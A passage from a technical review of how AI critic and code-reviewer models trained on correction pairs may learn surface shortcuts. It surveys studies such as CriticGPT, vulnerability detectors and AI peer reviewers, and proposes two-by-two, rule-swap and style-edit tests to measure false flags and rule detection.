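This is a different fault from the one expected in a critic trained on correction pairs. A detector that had learned to recognise the traces of a fix would do well on matched pairs, because only the fixed version contains them. The difference probably comes from the training mix. When the training data consists only of correction pairs, content shared by both versions cannot help a critic tell them apart. But PrimeVul's training set has about 179,000 harmless functions, only a few thousand of which are fixed versions of vulnerable ones,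 so a detector can lower its error by learning which kinds of function tend to have flaws. Similarly, if a company added many unrelated compliant replies to its refund pairs, its critic might learn to flag any reply that mentions money.

Ding and colleagues tried two remedies on UniXcoder. One penalized missed vulnerabilities more heavily, and the other used a training objective that pushes apart the model's internal representations of functions with different labels. The second remedy raised the share of pairs in which the model labeled both functions correctly from 1.6% to 2.3%. GPT-3.5 labeled both correctly in 1.2% of pairs after fine-tuning on PrimeVul, compared with 6.2% when prompted to reason step by step. The fine-tuned model labeled both functions as not vulnerable in 91% of pairs.

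### Newer models on matched pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran 68 newer models on matched pairs. They prompted the models without training them, so these results concern the difficulty of the task more than the effect of learning from corrections. They also provide a better baseline than raw accuracy on pairs. A program that flags each function at random with probability $p$ gets a pair right, or exactly reversed, with the same probability:

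$$P(\text{both right}) = P(\text{reversed}) = p(1-p)$$

A detector that flags code at random with probability $p = 0.5$ has a correct share and a reversed share of 25% each. Subtracting the reversed share from the correct share removes what random flagging would score. By that measure, all five PrimeVul detectors score about 1 point or less.

Grok 4.3 did best of seven leading models on the researchers' own set of 1,000 pairs, with 25.4% right and 3.7% reversed. Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7% right and 1.9% reversed. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, but it flagged both versions in 81.9% of pairs and got only 11.1% right. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between correct and reversed pairs was indistinguishable from zero, and 64 gave the two functions the same verdict more often than chance would explain. *TREAT* (2025), an earlier evaluation,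 found the same tendency. The best prompted model labelled 69.5% of single PrimeVul functions correctly, but on matched pairs Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both versions 72.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B cleared both 81.3% of the time.

In one part of their study, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of 67 models, using the labels "vulnerable" and "fixed". On code from projects it had not seen, the classifier scored the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 76% to 83% of pairs, depending on the model. Simply calling the shorter function vulnerable would do better, because the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of pairs.

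The classifier relied on more than length. On 564 pairs whose two versions were nearly the same length, its median accuracy was 78%, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word counts. On the 125 pairs in which the fix had removed code, its median accuracy fell to 55%, which is not clearly better than guessing. It had apparently learned to recognise code that fixes tend to add.

This result comes closest of any here to showing that a model trained on corrections learns a typical feature of corrections instead of the flaw. But the added code is often the repair itself, such as a check that was missing, just as the corrected version in the refund pair was longer because the reviewer added a condition. The classifier may have learned one common way to fix a flaw and failed on the others, as Joshi and He found for models trained on a single type of edit.

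More deliberate training on pairs does improve results. *PatchCon* (2026), which treats each fixed function as a near-identical counterexample to the vulnerable one, distinguished the two versions significantly better than every baseline in its comparison. Among the models its researchers reproduced, it was also the most accurate on pairs whose vulnerabilities did not appear in training. This is evidence that models can learn the distinction, but success on new pairs doesn't show which difference the model uses, because new fixes also tend to add code. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier methods that learn from fixes for not ruling out interference from the changes in length that a fix causes.

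### Which case is closest to correction pairs

The writing scorers are the best guide to a critic trained only on correction pairs, because in their training data, too, the human-edited version was always the better one. They learned to recognise human editing very well, but they also learned something else. A rule-citing critic's mix of the two would depend on how closely the incidental edits are tied to the rule. They overlap heavily in LAMP but hardly at all with the refund rule, so the same training could do more damage there.

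The translation case is closer to that of a critic whose developer labels every changed word as a fault. The labels count incidental edits as faults, so a model that predicted them perfectly would still be wrong about which translations are faithful. The vulnerability detectors are relevant to critics trained on a broad mix of material, which can learn to predict faults from a text's subject.

Poor results in all three fields also have explanations other than shortcuts. Writing quality is partly a matter of taste, so no scorer can match every judgement. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code uses them, and nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs when they see only the function. Most of the trained models were also small or are now several years old, though the prompted models' results on code show that size and recency alone do not enable a model to detect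 a small but decisive change.

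## How often critics raise trivial or false problems

In everyday use, a critic mostly reads texts that break no rule, so its false flags can easily outnumber its correct ones. Some of the critics in this section were trained as critics, while others are general-purpose models that were only prompted. None of them learned from correction pairs, so their rates show how many trivial and false flags to expect from critics in general, but not how many a shortcut learned from such pairs would add.

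### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on each one.

1. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's answers to insert a subtle bug, which the researchers call tampering. The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in code review.
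2. The contractor checked that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this condition, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The same contractor compared four critiques of the tampered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learned to predict how contractors ranked the critiques overall, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

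In step 3, contractors used seven-point scales to rate whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and how concise it was. They also marked separately whether it contained any nitpicks and any "fake problems" (called hallucinated problems in this report).

The reward model was trained on the overall ranking, not on the answers about nitpicks. Contractors were instructed to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. A nitpick therefore reduced the critic's reward only if it lowered a contractor's overall opinion of the critique.

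### CriticGPT's nitpicks and hallucinated problems

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier rater had caught. They compared it with ChatGPT, which received only a prompt, and with human contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. In a fourth condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques. The raters did not know who or what had written each critique.

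Human critiques had the lowest rate of nitpicks and hallucinated problems, followed by the human-machine teams, CriticGPT and ChatGPT. Training reduced the problem, but McAleese and colleagues write that the absolute rate is "still quite high". The teams probably did better than CriticGPT alone because contractors often deleted some of its comments. The paper shows the rates in a bar chart and gives no percentages in the text, so exact figures can only be estimated from the bars.

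In one published sample, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT overstated the severity of the other issues in this answer.

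Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes this partly to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems. But raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 63% of comparisons, even though the human critiques had far fewer of both. Raters seem willing to accept some bad comments in a critique that finds more bugs, and a reward model trained on their rankings will learn the same tolerance.

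### Trading missed bugs against false claims

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or a hallucinated problem. Reinforcement learning alone produced a cautious critic. Its claims were more often right than ChatGPT's, but its critiques could be less comprehensive on natural bugs, which the researchers attribute partly to using less computation. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT trained at a more similar scale.

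To get longer critiques without retraining the model, they used a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS). It works as follows.

1. The program begins the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to choose a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program adds the marker to the end of both, forcing a further comment, and the critic writes four continuations of each. The program again keeps the best two.
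4. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, four from the first round and eight from each of the others. The program chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the search favours long critiques. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique that quotes two passages and 0.4 to one that quotes five. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, and with $\lambda = 0.3$ the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. A comment that lowers the reward model's score by more than $\lambda$ still makes the critique less likely to win.

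The researchers tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used the setting that averaged four for most of their results. They don't know which setting is best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection for each, which was too expensive.

Every FSBS candidate begins with a forced quotation, so the search as described cannot return an empty critique. This does little harm when nearly every answer contains a known bug. But a critic that checks rules would have to comment on something even when a reply to a customer is compliant, and it could easily pick an odd greeting or a stray exclamation mark.

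### What CriticGPT suggests about shortcuts

Tampering, unlike correction, makes the edited version the worse one. If the contractors' edits had left obvious traces, a critic could have used them to find the tampered passage without understanding the bug. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect tampered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left few simple traces. Schmaltz's classifier, by contrast, correctly identified about 80% of film reviews as original or revised. The difference may come from the instructions, since the contractors were trying to hide their changes, while people who correct a text usually have no reason to.

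Larger classifiers did better, but it is unclear whether they detected subtler traces or the bugs themselves. The researchers also looked at the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of these, so they must have used information the classifier had missed. The form of the reward probably helped too, because a critique counted as catching the bug only if it described that bug. With a label such as "violated", a critic can earn the reward by giving the right verdict for the wrong reason.

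Without the search procedure, CriticGPT learned from its data to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Similarly, a critic trained on refund corrections in which nearly all the rejected drafts contained an outright promise might ignore "you'll have the money by Friday", which makes the same promise in other words. Such a critic could raise fewer false flags and still be worse at applying the rule, so a falling rate of nitpicks does not by itself show that its judgement has improved.

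Nitpicks are also harder to measure than missed bugs. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique had caught a specific known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code came from ordinary low-rated answers, and agreed more when they had a description of an inserted bug. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this disagreement is why critics trained without tampered code performed much worse in automated tests. They also used tampering partly because style influences raters' preferences. When raters have no known bug to look for, a critique's style can affect its rating more, and the reward model can learn to favor that style.

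### OpenAI's later code reviewer

CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that it was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use. They trained a newer reviewer as part of OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models. It can search a project's whole codebase and run code, while most earlier automated reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code.

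The researchers deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making when the following value is positive:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{saving} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The reviewer should then make a comment only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. A nitpick that saves 2 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct, because checking it takes longer than that. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about stylistic comments, giving the example of a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

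Human evaluators compared several reviewers on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given a standard prompt and only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the codebase and the ability to run code reduced the false alarms, and training for code review improved the results further. The post shows the rates of incorrect comments only in a chart, much as the CriticGPT paper did.

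In everyday use, developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the trained reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. For code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, 46% of comments led to a change. These figures can't be converted into a false-flag rate, because a developer may ignore a comment that is true but trivial, or follow a harmless suggestion that wasn't needed.

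### AI reviewers on scientific papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 15 in machine learning. The AI reviewers read both the altered copies and the originals. Because the originals could contain real mistakes, the researchers did not count every flag on them as false. Language models and automatic checks sorted the flags into confirmed, false and ambiguous. A true but trivial complaint would count as confirmed, so the audit measures how often reviewers raise false problems but not how often they raise trivial ones.

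The table shows some of the results for the machine-learning papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies with tools for checking mathematics, numbers and citations.

| Reviewer | Trained as a critic? | Planted errors found | Flags on clean copies judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | No | 63.9% | 9% (12 of 131) |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | No | 81.1% | 13% (9 of 69) |
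| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | No | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Skepthical | No | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | Yes, on about 79,000 reviews | 1.7% | One of the two highest rates |
| PaperAudit-Bench | Yes | 2.8% | One of the two highest rates |

A poor reviewer can still have a low rate of false flags. Gemini had the lowest rate on these papers, but with this prompt it raised almost no flags about mathematics or numbers and missed most of the planted errors. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 raised fewer false flags than before, but they made up a larger share of the total because the prompt also roughly halved the number of flags about general issues, and those flags were rarely wrong.

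Across the systems built on leading models, 30% of flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Mathematics accounted for half of the false flags in both fields. However, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematics flags were false, so the check may have favoured Skepthical over its competitors. The only human check of the judgements covered a single paper and looked at planted errors, not false flags.

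The only two reviewers trained as critics did worst on both measures, even on machine-learning papers, the field they were trained on. Both use small models, with about 8 and 14 billion parameters, and their size alone could explain the poor results. Alternatively, OpenReviewer may have learned what reviewers typically complain about without learning to find the faults, but the audit did not test this.

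### False flags by criterion

In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) measured how false flags vary from one quality rule to another. They gave prompted models 13 written requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station and asked which ones broke a set of standard criteria. Three human evaluators had already agreed on the right answers. Claude Opus 4.7 checked the set 100 times. In a typical run, it found 33% of the problems and flagged 11% of the cases without a problem, and 48% of its flags were correct.

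The table gives the median error rates that the study reports for each criterion. The number of sound and faulty requirements can be calculated from these rates.

| Criterion | Sound requirements | Flagged anyway | Faulty requirements | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the standard pattern and style | 3 | 67% | 10 | 50% |
| Has only one possible meaning | 9 | 33% | 4 | 50% |
| States a single thing | 11 | 18% | 2 | 50% |
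| Is necessary | 12 | 17% | 1 | 100% |
| Is complete | 11 | 9% | 2 | 50% |
| Has the right level of detail | 11 | 0% | 2 | 50% |
| Reflects the need behind it correctly | 4 | 0% | 9 | 89% |

These results are only weak evidence that the model prefers surface features. Its false-alarm rate was highest for style, and it hardly ever noticed that a requirement misrepresented the need behind it. But the 67% represents two requirements out of three, and the complete failure on necessity is based on a single requirement. The model also missed half of the genuine style problems, so it wasn't particularly good at judging style either.

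Two other results show that a false-flag rate is not very informative on its own. In a typical run, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found none of the problems but flagged 15% of the cases without one. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24% of such cases in this set, but only 3% in a second set of 20 requirements by student engineers, which contained more obvious faults. The rate depends on the material as well as the model, so a critic's rate on a company's own texts may differ from its rate in a published test.

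### Why most flags can be false

Even a fairly good critic can produce mostly false flags when violations are rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 first drafts, of which 500 break the refund rule and 9,500 comply, and 30% of the drafts in each group contain a misspelling. One critic flags every draft with a misspelling. A second catches 60% of violations but also flags 10% of compliant drafts, and spelling has no effect on its mistakes. A third flags every draft that either of the other two flags.

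| Critic | Violations flagged | Compliant texts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags misspellings | 150 | 2,850 | 5% | 30% |
| Detects the rule imperfectly | 300 | 950 | 24% | 60% |
| Does both | 360 | 3,515 | 9% | 72% |

The spelling critic's precision equals the share of violations in the whole collection, so its flags are no better than picking texts at random. The second critic is wrong about three flags in four, but reading only the texts it flags still turns up violations nearly five times as often as reading at random. The third critic catches the most violations, so a company that counted only caught violations would think that adding the spelling shortcut had improved its critic.

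The general formula, where $\pi$ is the share of texts that break the rule, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the share of compliant texts that the critic flags, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half of its flags to be right, the second critic could flag only about 3.2% of compliant texts instead of 10%. Precision in the requirements study also depended on how common problems were. About a quarter of the cases contained a problem, and Claude Opus 4.7's precision was 48%. If only 5% had contained one and the error rates had stayed the same, the formula gives a precision of about 14%.

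Correction pairs hide this effect because half of the texts in them break the rule. In the invented collection of 1,000 pairs, the critic that flags misspellings had 86% precision because reviewers had removed most of the misspellings from the compliant side. The second critic would also have 86% precision on those pairs, with 600 correct flags and 100 false ones. On first drafts, however, precision is 5% for the misspelling critic and 24% for the second critic.

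### False flags that turn out to be right

Some flags count as false only because the label is wrong or covers too little. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had three models write answers from passages containing a planted false claim, then prompted the same models to check the answers against the original passages. The instructions asked the models to flag any factual error, but each answer's label recorded only whether it had repeated the planted claim. If a model flagged a different error, the flag counted as a false positive.

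A human reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false positives and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 of them the model had found a real error of another kind, 2 came from labeling mistakes, and 1 was unclear. In one case, an answer attributed a change in accounting rules to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but the source attributed it to a different body. The model correctly flagged this error, but because the answer had avoided the planted claim, the flag was counted as a false positive under the answer's label.

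The result doesn't show that false alarms are rare in general. One person made the judgements, and the researchers chose the cases to understand what caused the apparent errors, not to estimate how common they are. Even among similar cases, finding no genuine false alarms in a sample of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

Correction pairs can create the same mismatch. The label "not violated" on a corrected text usually concerns only the cited rule. If a critic checks the whole handbook and correctly flags the reviewer's new wording for breaking a different rule, an evaluation based on that label will count the flag as false. Reviewers also miss violations of the cited rule. Suppose that 2% of the 9,500 supposedly compliant drafts break the refund rule, and that the second critic catches 60% of them. Then 114 of its 950 "false" flags are right, and its precision is 33%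 rather than 24%.

CriticGPT's results suggest that such labelling mistakes are common. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer together with the critique. In 24% of cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the first included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

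Checking a critic's comments carefully takes time and expertise. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times she had dismissed a comment on her own old code, then found after an hour's work that it was right. OpenAI noted that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after seeing a hallucinated problem, so human checks can make a critic's precision look too high as well as too low.

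### Why many nitpicks do not prove a shortcut

A critic may also raise trivial problems because its training or instructions encourage it to find something. Most of the code that CriticGPT saw in training contained an inserted bug, so reporting no problems was rarely correct. The search procedure then gave longer critiques a bonus. Such a critic could produce many nitpicks even if no surface feature predicted the labels in its training data.

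Instructions can have a similar effect on a model that wasn't trained as a critic. Trębacz and colleagues moved their models between high recall and high precision by changing the guidelines from "share as many findings as possible" to reporting only critical and certain faults. They also consider over-sensitivity acceptable in a critic that supplies rewards during training, because its main job is to catch as many mistakes as possible. Precision matters more in a reviewer that developers use every day, so a model that seems careful when supplying rewards could seem like a nitpicker in daily use.

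Missing context also causes false alarms. GPT-5 raised fewer of them once it could read the rest of the codebase. Similarly, a critic that can't see that an agent has already checked an order may flag a proper refund promise, even though it applied the rule correctly to what it could see.

The distribution of false flags can help distinguish these causes from a shortcut, but their total number can't. In the invented drafts, the spelling critic flags all of the misspelt compliant texts and none of the correctly spelt ones, while the second critic flags 10% of each group. If a company's critic flags misspelt compliant drafts far more often than correctly spelt ones, and the two groups are otherwise similar, a reward for finding problems doesn't fully explain its mistakes.

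## Tests that separate rule detection from surface detection

Developers normally test a critic on correction pairs that they kept out of training. These pairs come from the same reviewers, so their corrected texts have the same greetings, capitals and full stops as those in training. A critic that relies on such features gets the new pairs right for the same reason it got the old ones right. On 1,000 new refund pairs, for example, the invented critic that flags misspellings should again label about 62.5% of the texts correctly.

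*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that a surface feature can be enough for high held-out accuracy. The paper's critics read a software agent's log and name the step where the agent went wrong. One dataset has 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game. The dataset's makers caused each error by adding an instruction at one step, which also left the logs with no written reasoning after that step. Picking the last step with written reasoning gives the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs.

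Xu and Gao trained two small models on these labels, twice each, and tested them on unseen tasks. The models were right 99.7% to 100% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 with only a prompt. Xu and Gao then filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning about the task and left the error in place. Accuracy fell by 98 and 99 points in the two versions of the smaller model, and by 36 and 31 points in those of the larger one. Before training, the same added text had lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 4.5 points. The shortcut came from planting errors, not from human correction, so the result doesn't predict how strong a shortcut correction pairs would produce.

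### Crossing the violation with the surface

Correction pairs lack polished texts that break the rule and rough texts that obey it, so a better test adds both. Together with the two kinds already in the pairs, they form a two-by-two design. The table gives invented flag rates for a critic of the refund rule.

| | Violating | Compliant | Effect of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
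| Polished | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| **Effect of the surface** | **50 points** | **50 points** | |

Averaging over the rows and columns gives

$$\text{violation effect} = \frac{(90-55)+(40-5)}{2} = 35, \qquad \text{surface effect} = \frac{(90-40)+(55-5)}{2} = 50$$

This critic responds to the rule, but more to surface features. Held-out correction pairs cover only the 90% and 5% cells, and the 85-point gap between those cells is the sum of the two effects. The critic correctly labels 92.5% of the texts in those pairs but only 42.5% of the texts in the other two cells, which is worse than guessing.

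Critics with very different habits can get the same result on held-out pairs.

| Critic | Rough, violating | Polished, violating | Rough, compliant | Polished, compliant | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to the rule | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Responds to both | 90% | 40% | 55% | 5% | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| Responds only to the surface | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 92.5% | 50% |

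Testers should report all four flag rates, because the averages can also hide a weak effect in polished texts. If the violation raised the flag rate by 60 points in rough texts and 10 in polished ones, the average effect would still be 35. With 100 cases, each in all four versions, the standard error of each average effect is about 4 points if the versions are treated as independent.

For a scorer, the average score replaces the flag rate. For a critic that writes comments, a flag should count only if it cites the refund rule and describes the unconditional promise. Otherwise, a complaint about exclamation marks would count as detecting the violation.

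### The four refund texts

| | Violating | Compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Rough | "hi, sorry about that!! we will refund you today" | "hi, sorry about that!! i will check your order and if it qualifies we will refund you" |
| Polished | "Hello, I am sorry about the delay. We will refund you today." | "Hello, I am sorry about the delay. I will check your order, and if it qualifies we will refund you." |

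Two of these texts are the original correction pair: the rejected draft and the reviewer's correction. The tester makes the rough compliant text by applying only the repair to the rejected draft, and the polished violating text by undoing only the repair in the correction. Both polished texts therefore keep the reviewer's own habits, including any the tester hasn't noticed.

In both rows the compliant text is eight words longer, so a critic that flagged short texts would appear to detect the violation. Adding "Thank you for being so patient with us." to both violating texts, in lower case for the rough one, makes the lengths equal. A critic could also rely on the word "if", which occurs only in the compliant texts. A larger test set should include compliant replies without it, such as "I have checked your order and will refund you today", and violating replies with it, such as "We will refund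 you today. Write to us if you have questions."

### Three further tests

The two-by-two design needs new texts with reliable labels. Three other tests need less writing, though each answers a narrower question.

| Test | Input | Output | What a result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-only model | Measurements such as length, capitals, spelling errors and greeting, without the text | Accuracy on held-out pairs | High accuracy means that a model can predict the labels without the rule |
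| Rule swap | The same text with the rule hidden or replaced by an irrelevant one | Share of flags that disappear | Flags that remain don't depend on the rule |
| Style-only edit | The same text and rule, with spelling, punctuation or greeting changed | Share of verdicts that change | Changes beyond the critic's normal variation show that it uses the surface |

### What a surface-only model can show

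A surface-only model is a partial-input model, one that sees only part of each example. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to train and test one. The tester reduces every training and test example to a chosen part of the input, then trains a new model from scratch and tests it. For the refund rule, the chosen part has to leave out the promise. Unlike the $z$-test for single features, a surface-only model can combine several weak clues.

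If the model does well, the pairs contain a usable shortcut, but they may contain one even if it fails, because a shortcut can depend on a combination that the model isn't given. To show this, Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence. When the premise contained code word A, the label was entailment if the hypothesis contained B, contradiction if it contained F and neutral if it contained D. Every code word occurred equally often with all three labels, so a model given one sentence could only guess, while a model given both could get the label from the code words without understanding either sentence.

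The real SNLI data has a milder case. A BERT classifier that read only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the classifier had got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". A person couldn't infer a contradiction from that, but the training data paired captions of children smiling at a camera with false statements that a child was crying.

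Correction pairs could contain the same kind of combination. Suppose one group of reviewers changes "Hi" to "Hello" in replies to delivery complaints, and another group changes "Hello" to "Hi" in replies to an equal number of billing complaints. The greeting alone then doesn't predict the label, so a model that sees only surface features fails. A critic that reads the whole reply can predict the label by combining the greeting with the subject.

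A successful surface-only model has the opposite limitation, because the critic might not use the shortcut the model found. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a student whose practice questions contain clues to the answers. If the teacher removes the relevant text, the student has to use the clues, but a student who gets the whole question may still learn to solve it properly.

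One test used two RoBERTa models trained on SNLI. One was given only the hypothesis and was right 70% of the time, and the other was given both the premise and the hypothesis and was right 91% of the time. For examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, the premise was rewritten so that the right label changed. In one case, a girl walking an ox in a green field became a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true. The hypothesis hadn't changed, so a model that ignored the premise would have given the old label.

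The full model was right on 76% to 90% of the rewritten SNLI examples in five of the six kinds of label change, but on only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. On 300 examples from a related task, it scored about 75%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a successful partial-input model is a warning, but not proof, that the full model is ignoring the rest of the input.

Xu and Gao found both outcomes in their agent logs. When they moved the end of the written reasoning, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points, and none of the 361 correct answers these models had given at the old end moved to the new one. These prompted models had access to the same cue, but only the models trained on the labels depended on it. RoBERTa was also trained on data with artifacts, so training doesn't always produce this dependence. The strength of the cue may explain the difference,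 since the hypothesis alone predicts 70% of SNLI labels, whereas the end of the reasoning predicts nearly every label in the logs.

A surface-only model also helps find useful test cases among ordinary held-out pairs. It mislabels texts whose surface features suggest the wrong label, such as a carefully written draft with a premature promise. The critic's accuracy on these texts, which Xu and Gao call residual accuracy, is a better measure of rule detection than its accuracy on all pairs. The method fails when the surface-only model makes almost no mistakes, because too few test cases remain.

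### Swapping the rule

In the rule swap, the tester keeps the text the same and changes the rule the critic should check. The table shows how the correct verdict changes for the two polished refund texts.

| Rule in the input | "We will refund you today." | "...if it qualifies we will refund you." |
|---|---|---|
| Do not promise a refund before the order has been checked | Violated | Not violated |
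| Do not mention competitors | Not violated | Not violated |
| Promise a refund in every reply to a complaint | Not violated | Violated |
| The original rule, except in replies about a delay | Not violated | Not violated |

The irrelevant rule about competitors is the simplest replacement, but a critic could pass that test by rejecting any unfamiliar rule as inapplicable. The reversed rule in the third row prevents this, because the critic must drop the old flag and raise a new one. The exception in the last row tests whether the critic uses the details of the rule or only its subject. Both polished texts apologise for a delay, so the exception covers them. *SingGuard* (2026) uses similar changes, such as new exemptions and narrower rules, to create training examples for a guard model, and these would work equally well as test cases.

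Deleting one rule is a more informative test than deleting all of them. *LPG* (2026) reports both tests for three guard models. Without any policy, the models mostly defaulted to "safe", which could happen even if they had never compared the text with a particular rule. In the other test, the researchers deleted only the rule that an unsafe text had broken, so the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36%. These models differ in more than their training, so the comparison can't show that specialised training caused the lower figure. It does show that a critic built to apply written rules can keep its verdict after the relevant rule is removed.

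Reversing the rule can be an even harder test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the criterion for judging answers in medical conversations. The critic, a prompted 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. When the researchers kept the criterion but replaced an answer that met it with one that didn't, the verdict changed in 37.7% of 493 pairs. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria and replacement answers. The researchers checked their quality by hand, but acknowledge that ambiguous criteria or badly constructed answers may explain some of the failures.

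### Changing only the style

A company can test a critic with style-only edits on thousands of unlabelled drafts, because the tester only has to be sure that each edit doesn't change whether the draft breaks the rule. The company should count lost and gained flags separately. If correcting the spelling and greeting removes 200 flags and adds 10, the critic probably treats untidiness as a sign of a violation.

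Many language models give slightly different answers each time they run, so some verdicts change even when the input doesn't. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) measures this variation by running each critic twice on identical input. The study then renumbers the levels of a marking scheme without changing their meaning, and counts only disagreement that exceeds the difference between the identical runs. The same control works for style edits and rule swaps. If 3% of verdicts change between identical runs and 11% change after a style edit, the edit accounts for about 8 percentage points.

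An edit can also be too weak to show whether a critic relies on surface features. Xu and Gao had a model paraphrase the faulty step in each log, and the step before it as a control. Neither paraphrase made a clear difference to the accuracy of GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. But a simple classifier that had learned to recognise faulty steps from their wording still found 273 of 285 after the paraphrase, so most of the wording clue was still there. A tester can make the same check by running the surface-only model on the edited texts. If its predictions hardly change, unchanged verdicts from the critic are only weak evidence that it doesn't rely on surface features.

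### Clean and faulty pairs in two benchmarks

Two recent benchmarks include pairs that measure missed faults and false alarms together. Both tested prompted models, so they show how the method works and how such models perform without training on corrections.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives models requests for recommendations, some of which contain a false or missing premise. For example, a clean request names The New Press as a book's publisher, which matches the catalogue given to the model. The faulty version names Harvard University Press but is otherwise identical. In the two-by-two design, such a pair compares a violating and a compliant text in the same row.

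In the control experiment, 11 models answered 400 such pairs, giving 4,400 responses to each kind of request. They wrongly criticised 24 clean requests (0.55%) and caught the fault in 2,176 faulty ones (49.45%). The paired score requires both answers to be right:

$$\text{paired score} = P(\text{clean request not criticised and faulty request criticised})$$

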